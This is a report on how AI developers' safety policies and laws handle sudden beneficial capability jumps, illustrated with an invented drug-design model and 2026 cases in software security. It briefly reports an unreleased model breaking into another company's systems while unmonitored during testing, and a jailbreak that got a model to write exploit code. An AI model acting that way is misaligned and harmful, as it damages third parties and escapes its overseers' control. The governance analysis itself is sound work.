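# Sudden beneficial jumps in AI capability: how labs and regulators should prepare

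## What is a sudden beneficial capability jump, and how can it destabilize?

AI models are programs that learn their abilities from large amounts of data rather than from hand-written rules. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable ones, and each new version can usually do somewhat more than the last. A *capability jump* is a rise in what AI systems can do that is much larger or faster than the affected institutions had planned for. It is a *beneficial jump* if its expected direct effects are mostly good, which people have to judge before release and can get wrong.

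Even if no one misuses the system, a beneficial jump can be *destabilizing*, meaning that it forces people or institutions to change faster than they can without serious loss. The threshold depends on *absorptive capacity*, the amount of change an institution can take in over a given time while still doing its work. A software firm may reorganize in a month, but a court system probably needs longer.

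A *frontier safety policy* is a developer's published set of rules for testing its most capable models and for the safeguards they require. It relies on *triggers*, which are conditions set in advance that oblige someone to act when a model meets them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tie extra precautions to specific dangerous capabilities. A *benefit trigger* would instead respond to a large gain in usefulness.

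### Why steady progress can look sudden

Whether progress counts as a jump depends on how it compares with plans, so a jump can occur without a kink in any graph. There is a decent case that no kink exists. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that model capability has improved predictably with computation and data for six years, and concludes that the trend is "steady rather than sudden, so institutions can plan for it."

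Labs and regulators could try to forecast AI progress, but people who have tried have a poor record. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest, run by the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, in which professional forecasters predicted scores on two hard benchmarks (standardized tests for AI). Progress outran their forecasts, and experts in the field had guessed even lower. The forecasters were too low again in a follow-up for 2023. The trend is also not perfectly steady. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates an acceleration to the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, although one of its four measures showed no acceleration.

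Even a smooth trend can produce an abrupt effect once a skill becomes reliable enough to use. Suppose a job takes fifty steps and one wrong step spoils it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about 8% of these jobs, since 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08. At 99% per step it will finish about 61%, and at 99.9% about 95%. (This assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them, which is never quite true.) An improvement of less than five percentage points per step can therefore turn a tool that is useless to customers into one they can depend on.

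*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general point in symbols. Let *Z*ₛ be a continuous score for a model of scale *s*, and τ the score a task requires. A pass/fail test records 1 if *Z*ₛ is at least τ and 0 otherwise, so the recorded result can jump even when *Z*ₛ rises gradually. Researchers dispute whether this explains every apparent jump. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the jumps to the choice of metric, while Du and colleagues find abilities that appear only once a model's error in predicting text falls below a certain level, whichever metric they use. The dispute matters less for planning than it seems to, because a researcher can choose a smoother metric, but an engineer deciding whether to build from a calculation still needs a pass/fail answer.

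Sometimes a model's capability can jump without new training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, where models improved sharply once people prompted them to work step by step.

A falling price can have the same effect as rising capability. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question; less than eighteen months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The price of a million such questions would have fallen from about $300,000 to about $400. Prices fall fastest, by about 75-fold a year, when a performance level is new, so an institution that dismisses a system as too expensive may soon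 have to reconsider. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

A jump can also come from progress that outsiders don't see until release day. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's AI research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate is that capabilities are advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. At double speed, a company that withheld its models for six months would then release about a year of ordinary progress at once.

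A jump in measured capability does not always mean a jump in performance on real work. METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task, in human expert time, at which METR predicts a system will succeed half the time. Most jobs require a higher success rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of that measure with what OpenAI and Google disclosed about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 trial of six models on the group's own work tasks, in which none met its standard for an employee.

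Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. An institution therefore learns little from hearing that a system is "ten times better" unless it also knows which ability improved and from what starting level.

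### From training to open weights

A model reaches the public in steps, and each step changes who can use it and who can see it.

AI models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes how developers then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful and honest assistant, among other things.

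*Internal deployment* is a company's use of its own model before or without public release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains how much this differs from what customers get. Staff may use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and may let the model read private code, change experimental code or launch training runs. The system can also change continuously, without version numbers. Outsiders see no user reports, press coverage or independent tests, so regulators mostly know what the company tells them. Internal deployment still affects the public, since a company can use its internal model to build later products. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls internal deployment a key source of both benefits and risks.

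In a *staged release*, the developer gives access to small or vetted groups first and widens it as evidence comes in. A *general release* makes the model available to any customer, but the model still runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can watch for abuse, change the model or switch it off. Some developers also publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then download this open-weight model, alter it and run it privately, and nobody can recall the copies.

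Not every model goes through all of these steps, since some never leave the company and others go almost straight to open weights. Even if one developer keeps its weights private, others may release theirs. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

A capability's social effects come some time after its release. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: the capability first exists, probably inside its developer; it spreads into ordinary products; and it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. Historically, the gaps between such stages were long. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains lagged the adoption of electricity by two to four decades. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and Sarma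 and colleagues warn against assuming that the gaps will stay as long as they were. They suggest that safety measures should respond to the capability itself, while labour policy can wait for observed effects, though this advice depends on there being enough time between the capability's arrival and those effects.

### Five ways a useful system can unsettle a society

1. The same ability serves attackers. A model that finds flaws in a hospital's software so that the hospital can repair them will also find them for a gang that wants a ransom.

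2. Work and income shift. If a model drafts routine contracts for a few dollars, clients save money that same week, while a junior lawyer with student debt may need years to build another career.

3. Checking and reviewing cannot keep up with output. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group explains that about 1,000 test runs of a model should in theory take a day, but that the evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, partly because software breaks and partly because several people must review the suspicious runs.

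4. Early holders gain power over others. A developer that keeps its best research model private can use it to build the next one, and widen its lead before any rival or government knows that the first one exists.

5. People come to depend on something that may be withdrawn. A clinic that stops hiring radiologists because a model reads its scans well is in trouble on the day the developer retires the model or a regulator suspends it.

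Only the first of these requires misuse, so a test for dangerous capabilities is unlikely to detect the other four. The remedies can also conflict. Keeping a model from attackers means restricting it to a few chosen users, who then become the early holders.

### An invented example: the drug-design model

A hypothetical example helps distinguish these problems. Suppose a developer trains a model that designs promising drug candidates, molecules that look worth testing as medicines, ten times faster than before, but scores no higher than its predecessor on any dangerous-capability test. The example is not based on a real model, and all its numbers are invented.

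Even if AI produces ten times as many drug candidates, the number of new medicines may not rise tenfold, because chemists must still make the molecules and doctors must still test them on patients. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that the physical parts of scientific research will have advanced proportionally less by 2030 than the digital parts, creating strong incentives to push through the physical bottlenecks. Suppose a country's clinics can run 120 new trials a year, and the number of candidates researchers bring them rises from 100 to 1,000. Someone has to turn away 880 of them, perhaps without time to read the files properly, and will hear from patients' groups and investors that the trials themselves are the problem. Meanwhile, a drug company with a few months of exclusive access to the AI might patent the best molecules for a whole class of disease.

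Holding the model back also has a *cost of delay*, the benefit lost because a useful system comes out later than it could have. This is hard to estimate even roughly here. If good candidates are scarce, a month's delay to the model could mean a month's delay to a treatment. If the clinics are already full, patients might lose almost nothing. The benefit of waiting is *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open until people know more. The developer can widen access next month, but it cannot take back published weights. Medicines regulators have a middle course called *conditional approval*. They permit a product's use on early evidence, require more evidence to be gathered, and can withdraw the permission.

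### Whether anyone can call a jump beneficial in advance

Some readers will object that no jump is "mainly beneficial", because the useful ability and the dangerous ability are the same. The drug-design model illustrates this. To propose safe medicines, it has to predict which molecules are poisonous so that it can discard them, and anyone who kept the discarded molecules would have a list of poisons.

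This is often right as a claim about abilities, and very nearly right in software security. But the label "beneficial" is about expected effects, which depend on who has access, what else they need, and how fast other people can defend themselves. A drug company with a list of medicines has chemists and trial sites waiting, while a poisoner with a list of poisons still has to make one and deliver it. The label therefore applies to a model together with a plan for releasing it. The same model could deserve the label while forty vetted laboratories use it under contract, and lose it once anyone can download the weights.

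Calling the jump beneficial is also a forecast that its expected effect is clearly positive. That effect is Σ *p*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the chance of outcome *i* under a given release plan and *v*ᵢ is its value, good or bad. Rare outcomes can dominate the sum. If the benefits are worth 1 and nearly certain, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harm 2,000 times as large makes the total negative. The objection still applies here, because people are worst at estimating small probabilities of large harms.

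At present the developer makes most of this forecast, because only it has the model during internal deployment. It also stands to profit from a favourable forecast. Outside checks are limited. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. Anthropic concedes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world can't see what happens inside AI labs, and it plans to embed outside evaluators.

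The forecast can fail because the tests miss something. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities they track are also getting harder to measure. Unchanged danger scores for the drug-design model would therefore be weaker evidence than they look, particularly if no test covered poison design or if users later found a better way to prompt the model.

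The benefits may also fall short. METR found that AI agents perform substantially worse when people score their work as a whole than when automatic checks score it. AI models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Drug candidates that look promising could disappoint in the same way, after clinics had reorganized to receive them.

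A forecast that was right on release day can go out of date. If the developer judged the model beneficial because it assumed only forty laboratories would have it, that judgement holds only until someone publishes an open-weight model of similar strength. Based on Epoch AI's figures, that might take a year.

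## What do current frontier safety policies and laws do when the surprise is good?

The frontier safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no requirements triggered by a model's benefits, and neither do the laws in California and New York. A developer with a very useful new model has special duties mainly if the model is also dangerous in one of a few listed ways. Where benefits appear in these documents, it is mostly as a reason to accept risk, so a larger benefit makes release easier to justify. A few clauses come closer to covering a good surprise, and most of them are Anthropic's.

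### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version when it updated its policy page on December 2. The policy is voluntary and concerns catastrophic risks, by which Anthropic means the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems." It has four thresholds:

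- A model significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.
- A model can stand in for the few world-class specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind.
- People rely heavily on AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage, and so make a later global catastrophe much more likely.
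- AI systems fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists the measures it expects to carry out itself, whatever other developers do, and a more demanding set that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

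The difference is large at the research threshold. There, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong case that its models won't significantly help anyone cause a catastrophe, including hackers backed by powerful states and malicious employees with full access. Its own plan is mostly a list of projects: ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development that AI systems search for problems, regular tests of its models' behaviour, and published reports with outside review. Anthropic finished some of this early. It had launched the security projects by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company completed a goal of finding weaknesses in its own safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them.

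The split dates from February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, reports that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic says it dropped that promise because if a careful developer stops alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." That argument is about danger, but it would apply at least as strongly to a benefit trigger. A developer that held back a useful model for society's sake would lose customers to any rival with a similar one, and society would still face the disruption.

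### Where benefits enter

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Its policy requires each report to include a risk-benefit determination, in which the company explains whether and why it believes "the identified risks are justified by corresponding benefits."

This is the main place where benefits count, but the policy limits the identified risks to catastrophic ones and puts no such limit on the benefits. In the invented drug-design example, the medicines the model might lead to would count in its favour, but the overloaded clinics and the drug company that patents a whole class of treatments would not count against it, because neither is a catastrophe in Anthropic's sense. Anthropic may discuss such effects, but it can leave them out and still comply fully.

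If Anthropic judges the risk from AI across the industry to be high, and defends going ahead partly on the ground that other developers' models pose the risk anyway, it must also describe any benefits of keeping its existing models available or of advancing capabilities further. If that defence plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the report.

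The clause closest to a benefit trigger governs when Anthropic must publish a risk analysis. If Anthropic publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of the new model without waiting for the next Risk Report. A good surprise could meet this condition because the test is capability rather than danger, but the analysis only has to cover the policy's usual risks. For models that Anthropic uses internally, the duty arises only if the risks from sabotage or automated research significantly exceed those already analysed. Anthropic could therefore use an extraordinarily useful but no more dangerous model internally without triggering this clause.

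### Energy, robotics and the test for automated research

The research threshold is the only one of the four that treats fast progress as a danger in itself. Anthropic names energy, robotics, weapons development and AI as examples of fields where fast progress could upset the balance of power. Much of that progress would be welcome. A cheap new source of clean energy would be a very good surprise, but it could still ruin a government that depends on oil exports.

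Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), from April, named the same four fields but planned to evaluate only AI research. July's version keeps this limit: "For now, our evaluations will focus specifically on AI R&D." The threshold itself also covers only AI research. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. An equally large leap in robotics would meet neither condition.

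Anthropic's reasons for the restriction are that AI research suits the strengths of current systems, is easier to assess than other fields, and could by itself bring on all the other threats very quickly. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic uses AI research as an "early proxy" for automated research in general. The proxy gives early warning if AI research is automated first and other sciences follow, but it would miss a specialised system that transformed chemistry without much changing AI research, roughly as in the drug-design example.

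What counts as dramatic acceleration takes some arithmetic. Anthropic requires a doubling of the rate of progress, meaning that one year brings as much as two years would have brought before. In its illustration, developers use three times as much computing power each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, so that the effective scale of AI training grows 3 × 3 = 9 times a year. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so the doubled rate is 81-fold growth in a single year. (Doubling the productivity of researchers would not be enough, since twice the research effort doesn't generally produce twice the progress.)

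In July, Anthropic added a second baseline rate that progress must double. Let *a* be the yearly growth factor that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and *b* the fastest it has seen without such help, sustained over at least three generations of models. In April, the actual growth factor had to reach *a*². Since July, it has had to reach *b*² as well. As an invented example, suppose that progress without significant help from AI would by now have slowed to 5-fold a year, that the fastest earlier rate was 9-fold, and that actual progress is 30-fold. That passes the April test, which requires 5² = 25-fold, but fails the July test, which also requires 9² = 81-fold. The July version also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas the April version required only that it could.

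Anthropic says it made the change because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI at an accelerating pace. If help from AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, there is less reason to expect a runaway. Comparing progress with its fastest past pace is probably also more useful for the institutions that have to adapt, since people plan around the progress they have seen, not around what would have happened without AI. But many institutions could be in trouble well before a doubling.

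### Anthropic meets its own threshold

By the summer of 2026 Anthropic was close to the threshold. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted version. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

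Anthropic announced the crossing in the prospectus for its planned sale of shares to the public. Zinner compared three versions of the prospectus. On October 26 Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened. On November 10 it stated that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models." Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

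A day before that filing, Anthropic wrote in a safety document for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not appear to have met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic act on a doubling that it expects as well as one that it observes. Acting on expectations makes sense because by the time benchmark scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind those scores is already finished. But outsiders can't check the judgement. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

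Meeting the threshold had few immediate, publicly visible consequences. Anthropic said that it was evaluating the implications and would report further. The policy requires outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses the research threshold. But the determination was about future models and the general pace of progress, so it is unclear whether any existing model qualifies.

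Then, on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay saying the company was slowing down. News accounts differ on what it had delayed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described a delay in training. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes a more specific account from TechCrunch, in which Anthropic postponed the first stage of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January.

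Anthropic's plan for the research threshold does not include a pause. The policy lets the company pause whenever it sees fit, without a trigger, and Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. But a company that pauses for that reason may resume as soon as its own safeguards are ready, whether or not anyone else has had time to prepare.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

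OpenAI's equivalent document is its Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI closely tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe (thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), new (people could not have caused it in the same way without frontier AI), and "instantaneous or irremediable." Three kinds of capability met all five criteria: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

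A wave of job losses would clearly fail only the last criterion on this list. A sudden fall in demand for junior lawyers and programmers is plausible, could cost a large economy hundreds of billions of dollars, and might well not happen without frontier AI. Measuring it in advance would be hard but perhaps not hopeless. It fails the last criterion because people lose jobs over months or years and governments have ways of helping them. That criterion alone excludes most of what this report calls destabilization from the framework. OpenAI intended this, reserving its strictest procedures for harms that nobody could correct afterwards.

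OpenAI's framework has two levels for each tracked capability. At High, a model could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. At Critical, a model could open new routes to harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. For self-improvement, a model is High if it is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if it can do AI research fully on its own. One sign of that would be several months in which each new generation of models took a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024. That is roughly a fivefold speed-up, while Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, but the two companies measure different things, so the figures are hard to compare.

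In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, gives two causes. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into another company's systems during testing, and OpenAI had concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated the model's abilities. It responded with a new monitoring system, meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, and made the system compulsory during reinforcement learning of its most capable models. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost.

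Both causes were bad surprises, but the episode is also relevant to good ones. The underlying mistake was misjudging how capable a model was, and a developer can misjudge useful abilities just as easily.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework follows the same pattern. It defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. The September 2025 version covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, the acceleration of AI research, and models that might undermine human control.

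### What the policies say about competitors

All three companies make some of their precautions depend on what rivals do. Anthropic sets out three situations:

1. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if it loses its lead.
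2. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.
3. If a competitor adopts a clearly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but it won't necessarily delay.

These promises don't cover what may be the most likely situation, in which several developers are close together and at least one of them is careless. In that case, Anthropic has only its company plan and its own discretion to guide it.

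OpenAI's clause addresses the opposite worry, that a rival will release a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI confirms that this has happened, it may relax its own requirements, provided it judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, publicly acknowledges that it is doing so, and stays more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind describes some of its measures as recommendations to the industry, arguing that they do little good unless other developers adopt them too.

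Tying delay to a company's lead makes some sense, because a company that is well ahead can wait a few months without losing the market to a competitor. This applies to useful models as much as to dangerous ones. The developer of the drug-design model could most easily give clinics time to prepare while nobody else had anything similar. But Anthropic's promise covers only models that cross its research threshold, and the drug-design model does not.

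### The laws

GovAI notes that company policies of this kind later became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. The California and New York laws carry over much of the policies' narrow scope.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without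 meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. The single-incident requirement excludes nearly every kind of social disruption, however large, because disruptions such as the collapse of a labour market don't happen in one incident. Anthropic handles the law's requirements in separate compliance documents, so its Responsible Scaling Policy can use a looser definition of catastrophe.

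New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It imposes broadly similar transparency and incident-reporting duties, for similarly extreme harms.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers a wider range of risks. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also consider whether their models pose other risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code's examples include risks to economic security and risks from the concentration of power. A developer could choose to assess a beneficial jump in capability under this broader requirement.

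Benefits have no obvious place in a developer's decision about whether a risk is acceptable under the Code. Developers define risk tiers in advance, leave a safety margin, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable by those criteria. The Code therefore provides no way to account for what is lost through delay. Under Anthropic's policy, by contrast, a large enough benefit can in principle justify a risk.

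### The drug-design model under each text

The table applies the main clauses to the invented model. It assumes the developer's tests are right and the model is no better than its predecessor at anything dangerous.

| Text | Nearest clause | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Threshold for new chemical or biological weapons | No, though the developer would want to check with tests of poison design |
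| Anthropic | Threshold for automated research | No. The model speeds up drug research, and the test is about AI research |
| Anthropic | Early risk analysis for a much more capable model | Perhaps, on public release, but only for catastrophic risks |
| Anthropic | Risk-benefit determination | Yes, in the next Risk Report, with new medicines on the benefit side |
| OpenAI | High level for biological and chemical capability | Only if the model meets the level, as its predecessor may already have done |
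| Google DeepMind | Critical capability level for weapons | Only if the model reaches the level |
| EU Code | Duty to consider other risks to society | Possibly, if the developer regards full clinics or concentrated patents as such a risk |
| SB 53 | Report on releasing a new frontier model | Yes, if training used enough computing power to make it a frontier model |
| RAISE Act | Similar transparency duties | Probably, from January 2027 |

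The weapons row is less secure than it looks. In April, Anthropic's threshold for new weapons covered models that could "significantly help" an expert-backed team. Since May it has covered models that can replace rare specialists through the whole process, from designing the agent to spreading it. A model that is brilliant at predicting which molecules are poisonous, and no use for anything else, would have been likelier to meet the older wording. (In another respect the new wording is stricter. It counts weapons that could do about as much damage as COVID-19, where the old one required far more.)

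If the table is right, the developer could comply with every one of these texts whether it released the model to everyone on the first day or sold one drug company a year of exclusive access. The choice would matter a great deal to patients, clinics and competing firms, and these rules would leave it almost entirely to the developer.

### The case for keeping safety policies narrow

Anthropic defends the narrow scope of its policy. It writes that catastrophic risks "are not the only risks we consider important", that its usage rules and research on social effects deal with others, and that it wants this policy to stay focused on the central ones. This focus has considerable merit.

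Even a narrow trigger is hard to write. Anthropic revised its research threshold in April and again in July, and says that it "has proven difficult to operationalize." Although Anthropic was working in the field it knows best and using its own data, neither it nor METR could settle whether the July models had crossed the threshold. A trigger for "large gains in usefulness to medicine" would need a measure of usefulness, a baseline and a forecast of how hospitals would respond, and AI developers are not experts in any of these.

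Adding triggers could also weaken existing ones. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Zvi Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He would prefer developers to honour their thresholds even then. If he is right, developers would usually change or ignore a benefit trigger, because almost every model that met it would seem harmless. Staff who got used to doing this might become more willing to do the same with a weapons threshold.

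Another question is who should decide. A company that delays a medical model to protect the clinics is making public policy for patients who never elected it and have nobody to appeal to. Governments can raise taxes, pay unemployment benefits, fund more clinical trials and license professions, and voters can remove them. In the drug-design example, governments already make many of the decisions, since a medicines regulator must approve any new medicine before it reaches patients.

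These arguments seem strong enough to show that social disruption should not simply become a fifth threshold in Anthropic's policy. They are weaker as a defence of the whole arrangement, because they depend on governments dealing with whatever the companies leave out, and governments can't do that unless they know what is coming. Under California's law, the state regularly receives information about catastrophic risks from models in internal use, but not about a model that is about to send many more drug candidates into clinical trials. A medicines regulator might first hear of such a model on the day it is released.

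A commitment to give warning need not require as much of a developer as a safety threshold does. Anthropic suggests, in discussing automated research, that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding consequences. A developer could apply the same idea to useful models by promising only to notify the relevant authority some weeks before release. Governments would still make the hard decisions, as defenders of narrow policies want, and the developer could make the promise in a separate document without changing its safety policy.

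## How were the 2026 jumps in software security and mathematics handled?

In 2026, AI models became much better at finding flaws in software and at proving theorems. OpenAI's safety framework has a threshold for finding software flaws, and the US government worries about that ability. None of the company policies described above has a threshold for proving theorems. In security, companies or officials restricted access to new models four times between April and September, for two to nine weeks each time. In mathematics, companies published what they had and mathematicians adjusted afterwards.

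### Mythos goes to defenders first

On April 7, Anthropic gave an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to organizations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organizations also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use.

Anthropic attributes Mythos's security skill to its general programming ability, since a model that can understand and change complex software can also find its flaws. The skill is therefore probably hard to remove without making the model worse at ordinary programming. Anthropic could control who used Mythos and what they asked of it, but it couldn't sell the harmless abilities separately.

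Anthropic itself decided to hold the model back. None of the four thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy is specifically about hacking, so the company seems to have relied on its judgement rather than on a threshold. In a May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic explained that no AI company had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model.

Most of the evidence about Mythos's abilities came from Anthropic and its partners. In the first month or so, they found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Anthropic model two versions earlier. In outside testing, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos was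 the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and complains that Anthropic expects people to trust figures it won't explain in detail. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, because Anthropic accepts that many public models can already find large numbers of flaws. It claims that Mythos is better at finding subtle flaws and at showing how an attacker could use them.

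In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026), Anthropic announced about 150 more partners, many of them in fields such as power, water and healthcare. It expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. It also wrote that it had not yet developed the safeguards it needed for a general release.

A week later, on June 9, Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 generally available (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. According to Fortune (2026), an older model answers certain questions about cybersecurity and biology in place of Fable 5.

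Anthropic says it doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before launch. Even so, a week is a short time to go from lacking adequate safeguards to relying on them for a mass-market product. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the work was finished at the last moment or the standard changed.

### Washington takes Fable 5 offline

Fable 5 was available for three days. On the evening of Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a US export-control order that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. The company could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

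Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found it. They got Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

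Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models identified the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

If this is right, the jailbreak let attackers do almost nothing they couldn't already do with other tools, which is the comparison that matters. But Anthropic made this comparison itself, while it was unable to sell the product. The best outside support comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce. By Anthropic's account, researchers there tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. A defender of the order could reply that a harmless jailbreak may lead someone to a harmful one, and that officials shouldn't have to wait until that happens.

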